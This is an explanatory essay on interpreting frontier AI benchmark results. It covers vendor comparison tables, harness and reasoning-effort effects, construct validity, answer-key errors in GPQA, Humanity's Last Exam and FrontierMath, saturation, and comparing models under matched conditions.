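# Evaluating a frontier model on expert benchmarks and occupational task sets: what the results can and cannot show

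## What a developer claims when it publishes a comparison table

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. A handful of companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, release new ones every few months and publish a table of test results with each release. The rows are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The columns are the new model, the model it replaces and a few competitors. Buyers use the tables to choose a product, and researchers and officials use them to judge how fast the technology is improving.

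OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 page announcing the model of that name, lists forty rows of results under headings such as coding, professional work and cybersecurity. It compares Astra with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, three versions of Anthropic's Claude and one version of Google's Gemini. Gemini has figures in eight of the forty rows and dashes in the rest.

### Who runs the tests, and what a score is

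Developers run most of the tests on their own models themselves. For rivals' models, they either use published figures or rerun the tests, and notes under the table give some of the settings. The owner of a benchmark may also get access to a model before launch. Mercor did, and reported the results on its software-engineering test APEX-SWE in *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026). Independent firms such as Artificial Analysis and Vals AI run many tests on the major models and publish the results. Customers with early access run private tests, and Anthropic quoted a selection of their reports when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The developer decides which of these results go on its page.

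In the simplest case, a score is the share of tasks the model gets right. Mercor uses the share solved at the first attempt, known as Pass@1. Other tests give partial credit, mark a long piece of work against a list of criteria (a rubric), or turn people's preferences between two outputs into a rating like a chess player's. None of these scales has a natural unit. In OpenAI's table, GPT-6 Astra got 96.0% on one examination and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test listed under professional work, but readers can't tell from those two numbers which was the greater achievement. The 41.4% is easier to interpret alongside other models' scores on the same test, where GPT-5.6 Sol got 18.1% and the best Claude model got 31.4%.

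The other models' scores give readers a scale for judging the new model's score. The predecessor's score helps existing customers decide whether to upgrade, and the rival's score helps new customers decide which developer to buy from. The developer also has a plainer commercial motive. Fortune (2025) presented OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.2 as an attempt to quiet concerns that the company was falling behind Google and Anthropic, and a table that includes those competitors is an obvious way to do that.

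A comparison table can make a model's lead look more decisive than it is. In *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, Franzen (2026) found that at least one of the two new Claude models led on 13 of the 15 lines in Anthropic's launch table that November. But Anthropic chose the tests, and several lines had no score for Gemini 4 Carbon, Google's newest model. Some of the leads also belonged to Mythos, which Anthropic reserves for vetted users in cybersecurity and the life sciences.

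### Three kinds of evidence

Three kinds of test bear most directly on whether a model can do what trained people do.

Specialists write the questions in expert examinations, and each question has a fixed correct answer. A standard example is GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.0% on it, and the lowest score among the six models in that row of the table was 92.6%.

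In human-rated comparisons, people judge which model's output is better. In Artificial Analysis' AA-3D, models build interactive 3D scenes, and human graders rate them because there is no answer key. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra leads AA-3D with a rating of 1318, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 at 1271.

Occupational task sets draw tasks from the work of named occupations and ask for a deliverable, such as a report, a spreadsheet or a slide deck. The best-known is GDPval, which OpenAI built from the work of 44 occupations. Many lines in a release table belong to none of these kinds. In coding and cybersecurity especially, a program often checks whether the model's code does what the task required.

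The balance among these tests has shifted over time from exam questions towards practical work. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) starts its account of this shift with MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions across dozens of subjects. Next came tests that gave the model a task to complete, such as SWE-Bench (fixing software bugs) and MLE-Bench (training and analysing machine-learning models), and then SWE-Lancer, which used freelance programming projects and the sums clients had paid for them. OpenAI placed its own GDPval at the end of this sequence, so its account is not neutral, but the direction seems right. Models now often work as agents that take many steps, use software tools and hand over a result, and an exam score is little evidence of whether they can do that.

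### Four claims in one pair of numbers

One line of the GPT-6 Astra table concerns Terminal-Bench Science, a benchmark of scientific research workflows that a model carries out as an agent. OpenAI reported 64.6% for Astra and 52.6% for Claude Fable 5.1. A reader could take that pair of numbers as support for any of four claims, each stronger than the one before:

1. GPT-6 Astra, set up as OpenAI set it up, got 64.6% on these tasks.
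2. It would beat Claude Fable 5.1 on other tasks of the same sort.
3. It is better at the kind of scientific work that the tasks stand for.
4. It is the more capable model in general.

Claim 1, the score itself, depends on more than the model. During a test, the model runs inside a harness, the software that supplies its prompts and tools and sets its time limits and retries. It also runs at a certain reasoning effort, a setting for how much computation it spends before it answers. The score therefore applies to a configuration, meaning one model at one effort in one harness. R&D World reported that Claude Opus 4.8 went from 74.6 to 82.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 after Anthropic switched harnesses, with no change to the model.

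Safeguards also affect scores. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, yet on that benchmark Fable scored 84.3 and Mythos 88.0, because Fable's safety filters caused refusals on 20.9% of trials. On some other tests, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the prompts that Fable 5 refused. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 ranked at or near the top where testers allowed this substitution and dropped significantly where they counted refusals as failures or measured the two models separately. Claim 1 therefore needs a record of the configuration, any omitted items and how refusals were handled, detailed enough for someone else to repeat the test. Artificial Analysis includes part of this information in the entry's name, adding "Max, Default Fallback" to the heading of its *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* page.

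**The next set of similar tasks.** The tasks in a benchmark matter mainly as a sample, and another sample would have given somewhat different scores. Claim 2 therefore needs an estimate of how far the scores would move. Mercor gave one for APEX-SWE, where Claude Fable 5 got 65.5%, plus or minus 6.2 points, and Claude Opus 4.8 came second with 45.3%, plus or minus 6.3. The bottom of Fable 5's range (59.3%) is above the top of Opus 4.8's (51.6%), so the lead looks solid. The next three models got 41.5%, 41.3% and 40.8%, also with margins above six points. Their order, and even the gap between them and Opus 4.8, could easily change with a new set of tasks.

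Claim 2 also requires that both models be tested under similar conditions. On FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a code change is good enough to merge into a real project, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% and Gemini 4 Carbon 41.1%. Franzen noted that Fable ran at the "Xhigh" effort setting and Carbon at "Medium", which may explain some of the eight-point gap. Sometimes the test items also differ. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, and OpenAI's note that the Claude result leaves out nine tasks. Finally, neither model's training data should include the questions or their answers, since a memorised answer gives no reason to expect success on a new question.

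When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it said it believed this was the best model in the world for scientists. Newsroom America lists a new record on Terminal-Bench Science among the reasons. This is a version of claim 3, about the work behind the tasks, and independent results support it only partly. Artificial Analysis also ranked the model first on Terminal-Bench Science, but it ranked the model behind Claude Fable 5.2 on the hard part of CritPt, a physics reasoning test, so a physicist and a biologist might reasonably choose different models.

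To get from claim 2 to claim 3, a developer has to show that the tasks cover the important parts of the work and that the scoring rule gives credit for what the work requires. The second condition is easy to overlook. AA-Briefcase, a test of knowledge work, has two scoring methods. According to Franzen, Claude Opus 5.5 narrowly led Claude Fable 5.2 in head-to-head comparisons, 1,800 to 1,785, but Fable 5.2 met the written requirements more often. Which model is "better at knowledge work" depends on whether the employer wants output that people prefer or output that meets the specification.

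The best support for claim 3 would be an external criterion, which is an outcome outside the test that the scores can be checked against. Franzen suggested two that a software team could measure itself: how long a change takes to get through review and how often someone has to redirect the model.

**General capability.** OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". Its own table includes the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. Astra scores 61.2 on the index, lower than all three Claude models, including Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.7. OpenAI could fairly reply that Astra leads on most of the other lines, some of them by a wide margin, but the disagreement would then be about which tests should count and how much. Claim 4 needs results on a broad range of tests, preferably ones the developer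 did not pick, and some evidence that scores on different tests rise and fall together, so that one number can summarize them.

The tables are still useful. Claim 1 is often enough for an engineer who already knows that a benchmark resembles the job they need done, and fixed tasks with a public scoring rule are easier to check than a customer's testimonial. But it is a mistake to treat evidence for claim 1 or 2 as proof of claim 3 or 4.

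### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed. They wanted to measure qualities such as intelligence and anxiety, which nobody can observe directly, and had to work out what justified the claim that a test measured them. In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what a publisher should investigate before releasing a test. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) discusses the committee's four types of validity. A test has predictive validity if its scores agree with a later outcome, and concurrent validity if they agree with one measured at about the same time, as when a multiple-choice spelling test is used in place of dictation. It has content validity if its items fairly sample a defined body of material. Construct validity is needed when the tester interprets the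 score as a measure of a quality, called a construct, that no single procedure defines.

A score can be accurate and still not support the conclusion drawn from it. Suppose a teacher gives a page of arithmetic word problems in English to a girl who arrived from Brazil a month ago, and she gets 3 out of 20. The teacher has added up the marks correctly, and the girl would probably get about 3 again next week. But the test has measured her English, so the teacher would be wrong to conclude that she cannot do arithmetic.

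Messick (1987), in *Validity*, later broadened the idea by arguing that there is only one type of validity, construct validity, and that it calls for several lines of evidence. On this view, the older types are different ways of supporting the same interpretation. Messick (1990), in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use*, added that validity is a matter of degree and that new findings can strengthen or weaken it. For a benchmark such as GPQA Diamond, it is therefore more useful to ask how well the evidence supports a particular reading of the score than to ask whether the benchmark is "valid". The evidence may support claim 1 very well and claim 4 hardly at all.

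### How often benchmark designers make the case

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how far designers of language-model benchmarks had dealt with this. They started with 46,114 articles from the proceedings of six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, going back to 2018 for three of them and 2020 for the others, and ending in 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a first screening by a language model reduced them to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read the remaining articles, kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered a fixed list of questions about each.

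Claim 2 depends on uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, but the reviewers found that only 16.0% of the benchmarks used either to compare results. Claims 3 and 4 require evidence that a benchmark has construct validity, which 53.4% of the articles presented. The bar for that figure was fairly low, since it included articles whose designers merely suggested that their test better captured what users want, and some of the designers' arguments may be weak. The reviewers also found that 78.2% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but that nearly half of those definitions were contested, and that fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

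Bean and colleagues made eight recommendations for benchmark designers. Designers should say exactly what they want to measure and keep other demands, such as a fussy answer format, from affecting the score. They should choose items that represent the whole range of the task and acknowledge the drawbacks of any material they reuse. They should also check for leaked questions and hold some items back, report uncertainty, study the errors that models make, and explain why the benchmark is relevant to real uses. To illustrate the advice on choosing items, the paper uses AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators and therefore uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high AIME score is a poor guide to how well a model will handle large and awkward numbers.

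The review also applies the recommendations to GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems. It concludes that GSM8K is a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, although leaked questions have probably raised scores over the years. The same score is harder to interpret as a measure of "logical reasoning", because the problems also require reading comprehension and the designers did not separate the two. Claim 3 is therefore reasonable if the work in question is school mathematics, but it becomes doubtful as the description of the work broadens.

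The percentages warrant some caution. Two reviewers read each paper in a random sample of 46, and their agreement was moderate, at 0.524 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is full agreement. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without formal peer review, which are common in release tables, so its figures cannot show how many lines of a 2026 table rest on a well-supported test. Practice also varies between companies. Mercor printed margins of error with its APEX-SWE scores, while OpenAI gave none for any of the forty lines in its tables for GPT-6 Astra.

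## Expert-written examinations and when they stop telling models apart

OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra includes three expert examinations: GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath. Their organisers all followed roughly the same steps, collecting questions from specialists, removing the easy ones, having other specialists check the rest, and setting up automatic marking. What a score means depends on how well they carried out each step.

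### Writing the questions

GPQA, from 2023, is the oldest of the three. David Rein and seven colleagues had scientists write 448 questions with four options each. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), the questions were meant to be "Google-proof", so that a clever outsider with a search engine would still struggle. Model release tables normally report scores on a 198-question subset called Diamond.

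*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a much broader project by the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, supplied its 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects. The organisers paid $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and offered co-authorship for any accepted question. One published sample asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice, with at least five options, and the rest require a short, exact answer.

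Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, developed FrontierMath, and OpenAI paid for it. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) announced the benchmark in *FrontierMath*, with hundreds of unpublished problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. The answers are large numbers or complicated mathematical objects, so a guess has less than a 1% chance of being right. The first three tiers run from undergraduate to research level. Epoch later added a harder Tier 4, and one of its problem-setters explains in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) that the task was to invent problems a professional mathematician might work on or hand to an advanced postdoc. The current version has 295 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 43 in Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026).

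### Filtering out the easy questions

Rein's team used people to filter the questions. Skilled people from other fields tried them with unrestricted web access, spent an average of more than 30 minutes on each, and got 34% right. A question went into Diamond if both expert checkers answered it correctly and most of the non-experts did not.

Humanity's Last Exam used models to screen proposed questions. It tested each question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and also on o1-mini and o1-preview if the question had no image. An exact-answer question went forward only if every model failed. A multiple-choice question could still go forward if one model answered it correctly, since that might have been a lucky guess. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

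Epoch did something similar for Tier 4. Scientific American reports that by April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini could solve around 20% of the existing problems. The next month, 30 mathematicians met in California to write harder ones. InsideHook's *30 Mathematicians Took on AI in a Battle for the Ages* reports a reward of $7,500 for each problem o4-mini could not solve.

Filtering questions against current models keeps the ones they cannot answer, as intended, but it also keeps questions with a wrong answer key. A model that works out the true answer is marked wrong, so the question looks hard and passes the filter. Suppose that only 3% of the 70,000 attempted submissions to Humanity's Last Exam had a wrong key, and all 2,100 of them passed the filter. They would have made up 16% of the 13,000 questions that reached human reviewers. The problem grows as models improve, because fewer sound questions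 pass the filter while the faulty ones still do.

The filter also lowers the scores of the models used in it. On the finished exam, GPT-4o got 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores are partly by design, and they attribute the few points above zero to random variation between runs. OpenAI's o3-mini, which was not used as a filter, got 13.4% on only the questions without images. Some of its lead over o1 may therefore come from the filtering. For the same reason, a chart that starts with the filter models and ends with their successors will exaggerate the improvement.

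### Checking and marking

GPQA's expert checkers had to answer the questions themselves, which is a good way to find errors in the answer key. Humanity's Last Exam had a weaker check. Its reviewers all had graduate degrees and went through the questions in two rounds, but they did not have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. Five minutes is very little time to check a question that several frontier models had just failed to answer correctly. On FrontierMath, other mathematicians checked every problem for errors, ambiguities and shortcuts. A second review of a random sample then found mistakes in about 1 problem in 20.

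Multiple-choice questions are the easiest to mark, since a program only has to find the chosen letter, but guessing scores 25% on GPQA. A model that can answer a share k of the questions and guesses on the rest will score about k + (1 − k)/4. GPT-4 scored 39% on Diamond when the benchmark was new, which is what a model would score if it could answer 19% of the questions and guessed on the rest. Epoch AI gives no points for a GPQA answer in the wrong format, so a model that often gets the format wrong can score below 25%.

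Phan and colleagues used o3-mini to grade the exact answers in Humanity's Last Exam. It compared each final answer with the key and accepted equivalents, such as a fraction in place of a decimal. FrontierMath requires the model being tested to submit a short Python function that returns the answer, and a script checks the result. The model can also run code while it works.

### The people behind the human scores

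The experts who took GPQA had PhDs in the relevant fields or were working towards them. Across all 448 questions, they scored 65%, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes they recognised in hindsight. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* prints the 65% next to a description of the 198 Diamond questions, so a reader could easily mistake it for the Diamond score. LabIndex, a secondary source, lists 81.3% for experts on Diamond, but that figure is somewhat inflated because the organisers favoured questions that experts had got right when selecting the Diamond set. Subtracting 65 from GPT-6 Astra's 96.0 therefore doesn't give its lead over PhDs.

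Phan and colleagues reported no human score for Humanity's Last Exam, so the label "expert-level" refers to the people who wrote the questions. A human baseline would need a large panel of specialists, because the exam covers law, classical ballet, immunology and many other subjects, and nobody is an expert in all of them.

Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a competition at MIT in 2025. About forty people competed in eight teams. Roughly half of the participants were strong undergraduates, and half were specialists who had or were working towards a graduate degree. They had 4.5 hours for 23 problems and could use the internet, but not generative AI. The average team solved 19% of the problems, and 35% were solved by at least one team. OpenAI's o4-mini, at medium reasoning effort, solved 22%.

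Epoch estimated that the teams would have scored roughly 30–50% on the full benchmark, which has a different mix of difficulty. It had doubts about the method, because the same adjustment gave o4-mini 37% when its real score on the full benchmark was 19%. No team had a specialist in all four of the advanced subjects, and Epoch thought people would have done better with more time. Epoch had also chosen problems that suited the participants. The result is a reasonable guide to what a mixed team can do in an afternoon, but a poor guide to what specialists could do in their own field over several days. The competition had no Tier 4 problems, so there is no human score to compare with GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% on that tier.

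### Wrong answer keys

FutureHouse used independent experts and one of its AI literature-search agents to audit 321 chemistry and biology questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that peer-reviewed research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation.

Phan and colleagues then organised their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, and found that experts disputed about 18% of the answers. The figure would have been 25% if one dissenting expert had been enough to count an answer as disputed. From a sample of 200 questions, they estimate a rate of 15.4% for the whole public exam. They also point out that some answers come from contributors' own laboratory experience, which a literature search cannot confirm. That is a fair defence of those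 answers, but it means others cannot easily check them.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 as released, repaired 1,143 and could not settle 689. Some repairs changed only the written explanation, which does not affect the score, and the 689 include questions for which the team lacked the right expertise, so these counts do not show that nearly three quarters of the exam was broken.

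One of the repaired questions concerns speculative decoding, a way to speed up a language model by having a second model draft text for it to accept or reject. It asked what fraction of the draft the main model accepts when the same model does both jobs. The official answer was "less than 1", because of tiny numerical differences between hardware routines. In theory the answer is exactly 1, so a model that understood the method would have been marked wrong.

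When Zhai and colleagues tested seven models on the text-only questions, the corrections raised overall scores by 8 to 12 points. On the questions where the team had changed the wording or the answer, scores rose by 30 to 40 points. Comparing the two gains suggests that about a quarter of the text-only questions had a fault that could affect the score.

After the repairs, GPT-5.2 got 52% of those questions right, compared with 43% on the whole exam, and most of the other models also did better on them. One would expect this if many of these questions had passed the filter because of a wrong answer key and were never especially hard. However, the team used frontier models' solutions as part of its evidence, which may have moved some keys towards the answers that models tend to give. The team's members also work for Alibaba, whose Qwen models were among those tested.

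FrontierMath also had many faulty problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI said in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In the second version, released in June, Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, a total of 42%. The estimated error rate at launch had been 5%, so two rounds of review by mathematicians had missed most of the errors.

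In both cases the ranking of the models hardly changed. Zhai's seven models kept the same order, except that two tied models moved slightly apart. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch's announcements, reports higher scores and broadly similar rankings. Wrong answer keys seem to be a bigger problem for estimating how much a model knows than for ranking models by knowledge.

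They also put a limit on the best honest score, meaning the score of a model that always gives the true answer. Let w be the share of questions with wrong keys, a the model's accuracy on the sound questions, and m the share of wrong keys that its answers happen to match. Then:

score = (1 − w) × a + w × m

If 5% of an exam's answer keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95%. A model that scores 90% without matching any wrong keys has correctly answered 94.7% of the questions with correct keys. To score above 95%, a model has to match some of the wrong keys, whether by luck, by making the same mistake as the question's author, or because the key was in its training data.

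If 5% of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions had wrong answer keys, that would be about ten questions, and a model that answered everything correctly would score 188. GPT-6 Astra scored 190, or 96.0%. LabIndex also cites Epoch's estimate that about 8% of the questions, or 16, may be invalid. If all 16 had wrong keys, a model that answered everything correctly would score 92%, and one that guessed at random on those 16 would score about 94%. Several models now score above 94%, so either the estimate is too high or they are matching some of the wrong keys.

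The highest achievable score is lower on Humanity's Last Exam. If the experts who disputed 15.4% of the answers were right, a perfect model would get about 85%. The best score in OpenAI's table is 65.0%, by Claude Fable 5.1 with tools, which would leave about 20 points for improvement rather than 35.

There are now quicker ways to find bad questions. Stanford HAI describes a method that flags questions that unusually many models fail, then has a language model explain what might be wrong before a person decides. Across nine benchmarks, 84% of the flagged questions were faulty. Epoch has also begun to publish reviews of other organisations' benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in an October batch Epoch graded one benchmark as Verified and three as Flawed, while four more provided too little information for a verdict. Eight benchmarks are too few to give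 a general error rate, but it is discouraging that outsiders could not judge half of them.

### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. GPQA Diamond is saturated. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models and has archived its results page, *GPQA Diamond*. In the final ranking, from September 2026, 17 models from eight developers are within about three percentage points, or six questions, of each other. Gemini 3.8 Flash ranks above Claude Fable 5.1, although it costs about one thirteenth as much per token and scores seven points lower on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.

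The models' scores are still close together in newer results. Artificial Analysis measured 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra, and LLM Reference's *GPQA* lists 96.4% for Gemini 4 Argon, from a test that Epoch ran in October. One question is worth half a point, so the 0.1-point difference doesn't show that either model is better.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) quantify this idea in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap, which is roughly how much it would vary by chance. If the result is R, the saturation index is exp(−R²). The index is close to 1 when chance could easily explain the gap, and close to 0 when the models' scores clearly differ.

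In the Vals AI ranking, the first and fifth models scored 95.45% and 93.94%, a gap of 1.5 points. The paper's formula gives a standard error of 8.4 points, so R is 0.18 and the index is 0.97. An index of 0.9 or higher counts as very high saturation.

That standard error is larger than usual because Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of questions with its square root, to stop huge benchmarks from dominating the results. GPQA Diamond's 198 questions therefore count as 14. With the full number, the standard error would be about 2.3 points and the index 0.64, which is only moderate. Across all the team's benchmarks, the two settings gave much the same order from least to most saturated, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band.

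The study's main result is that 29 of its 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation. That count depends heavily on a technical choice, and the comparisons between benchmarks are more reliable. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated. Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age, although age differences between the groups make this less certain. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, but the trend was not statistically significant. Open-ended answers did not help, and keeping the questions private made no visible difference, though only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

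FrontierMath Tier 4 can still rank most models, but it can't show whether any later model is better than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI says that Astra "saturates" the test, and its score of 97.6% corresponds to 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch keeps private. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8% (36 problems) and Claude Opus 5 scored 73.2% (30 problems). The index for the five models in OpenAI's table is 0.18, which is low.

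Saturation can also be good news. Akhtar and colleagues point out that if a benchmark's questions are sound and cover the ability properly, scores near the top mean that the models can now do the task.

### The uses and limits of closed questions

Expert examinations are popular for good reasons. They are cheap to run. At Vals AI's token counts and prices, one pass of GPT-5.6 Sol through GPQA Diamond costs less than $20. They are also easy to repeat. The GPQA scores in OpenAI's table differ from Vals AI's by less than one point for the five models that both list. Marking depends little on a grader's taste or preference for a confident tone. It is also hard to do well without knowledge, since skilled outsiders with web access scored 34%. A model that scores 40% on GPQA Diamond is clearly worse at graduate-level science questions than one that scores 90%.

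The main limitation of expert-written examinations is that somebody must already know the answer to each question, and the answer must be short enough to mark. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* argues that problems whose answer is a number or similar expression usually require different skills from proof-based competitions or a mathematician's job. Epoch also cautioned that FrontierMath problems do not directly represent mathematical research. Phan and colleagues similarly wrote that a high score on their own exam would show expert-level performance on closed questions, but would not by itself suggest that a model could do research independently.

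Mathematics has since provided some evidence in the other direction. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, which has the top FrontierMath score, helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, down from the previous best of 240. But the proof is much better evidence of research ability than the exam score, and few of the other subjects in these exams have a similar result to compare scores with.

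Tests without these limits have other drawbacks. First Proof, which requires models to write full proofs for research problems, has only ten problems in each batch because checking proofs takes experts a lot of time. *Calabi-Yau at 50* says FrontierMath stuck to answers a computer could check for the same reason. Other tests use problems that nobody has solved but for which a program can score an attempt. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) describes one such set, FrontierCS, which has over 100 computing problems with no known best solution and scores each attempt from 0 to 100. Epoch AI recommends tests that measure how far a model can improve something, such as AlgoTune, in which models try to make numerical programs run faster. These tests have no answer key that could contain errors, and a later model can still beat the record.

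## Running two models under like conditions and testing the gap against chance

GPT-6 Astra scored 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 94.6%. The 1.4-point gap could reflect better knowledge of science, a difference in how OpenAI ran the two tests, or luck. A significance test can only assess luck, so a tester first has to make sure both models ran under like conditions.

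### The notes under the GPT-6 Astra table

OpenAI reports the highest score at any reasoning effort. It ran the GPT models in its research environment or through its programming interface, and it warns that ChatGPT may give slightly different output. Other notes apply to single rows:

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Best Claude score shown | How the conditions differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% | 30.2% (Opus 5) | Astra ran in OpenAI's own harness |
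| BenchCAD | 95.9% | 84.3% (Fable 5.1) | Claude scores come from a version with three modifications |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Extended | 64.5% | 64.9% (Fable 5) | Astra got an extra message asking for clean code that follows the project's conventions |
| HealthBench Professional | 63.4% | 60.9% (Fable 5) | OpenAI ran the Claude models; Opus 5 answered when Fable 5.1 refused |
| ExploitGym | 42.4% | 30.4% (Fable 5.1) | Astra had no six-hour limit; the Claude score comes from Mythos |
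| OSWorld 2.0 | 72.6% | 70.2% (Opus 5) | The benchmark's authors ran Claude on the official tasks, which Anthropic modifies in its own tests |

Not all of these differences favour OpenAI. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, using Mythos as the Claude model avoided the refusals Fable would have produced. OpenAI also says lifting the time limit made little difference, because its models are fast. The effect of the BenchCAD modifications is harder to judge, since nobody has published scores for both models on both versions.

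Figures in the table are also easy to miscopy. In plain text, the footnote number after Astra's 99.9% can run into the next cell, making Sol's 7.8% look like 17.8%. Columns are easy to confuse too. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives Fable 5.1 a score of 67.2 on a coding index, but in OpenAI's table that score belongs to Fable 5, and the cell for Fable 5.1 is empty.

### How much the harness can change

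ARC-AGI-3, the extreme case, consists of small puzzle games with no instructions. A model scores well if it works out the rules and wins in about as few actions as a person would need.

In July 2026, OpenAI investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes them to two features of the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, which summarises older material. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

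ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, then tested Astra both ways on games it does not publish. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's context features |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

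With no extra reasoning, Astra did far better in the second harness than it did at maximum effort in the first. OpenAI's table puts Astra's 99.9% next to Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the standard harness. In that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, Claude Opus 5 30.2% and Sol 7.8%. Astra's lead over Sol is still very large, but about 37 points of the published gap came from the software around the model. Opus 5 may gain as much from a different harness. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Opus 5 reached 99.95% in the company's own harness, although this is a vendor's result for its own product.

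ARC Prize defends the standard harness by arguing that every model gets the same minimal interface and has to select what to write down without help. OpenAI replies that a test should use the settings that customers use. Both positions are reasonable, and ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result. But a comparison under customer settings has to run every model in its own developer's harness. If one model runs in its own harness and the others in a generic one, the comparison meets neither standard. Artificial Analysis' coding index comes closer to a comparison under customer settings, with eWeek reporting scores of 67 for Astra in OpenAI's Codex and 70 for Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Claude Code.

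Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) took a middle course in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*. They gave seven models 100 software tasks with the same prompts, machines and grader, but let each model use the kind of editing tools its developer had trained it on. They acknowledge that the tools may account for some of the gaps between models.

### Limits, hardware and attempts

The same limit on run length can affect one model much more than another. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Astra took a median of 33 steps per run and Claude Opus 5.5 took 160. A limit of 100 steps would have left most of Astra's runs unaffected and cut off more than three quarters of Opus 5.5's. Vrdoljak and colleagues set the limit at 1,000. They also discarded and repeated any run that reached the step or output limit, including 55 by Gemini 3.8 Flash and 27 by Opus 5.5, which is more lenient than counting those runs as failures. A limit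 did affect scores in OpenAI's table, where Sol scored 5.5% on a set of recent browser vulnerabilities under a 300-turn limit and 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits.

Memory and processing power also affect scores when a model runs programs during the test. For Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, engineers ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. The model scored 6 points higher with no cap than with the recommended amounts strictly enforced. Up to about three times those amounts, the extra resources mainly prevented crashes, and the change in score was small enough to be due to chance. Beyond that, the model could install large software libraries and run heavy test programs, so it solved tasks it could not solve before. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points on such tests until the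 testers have documented and matched their resource settings.

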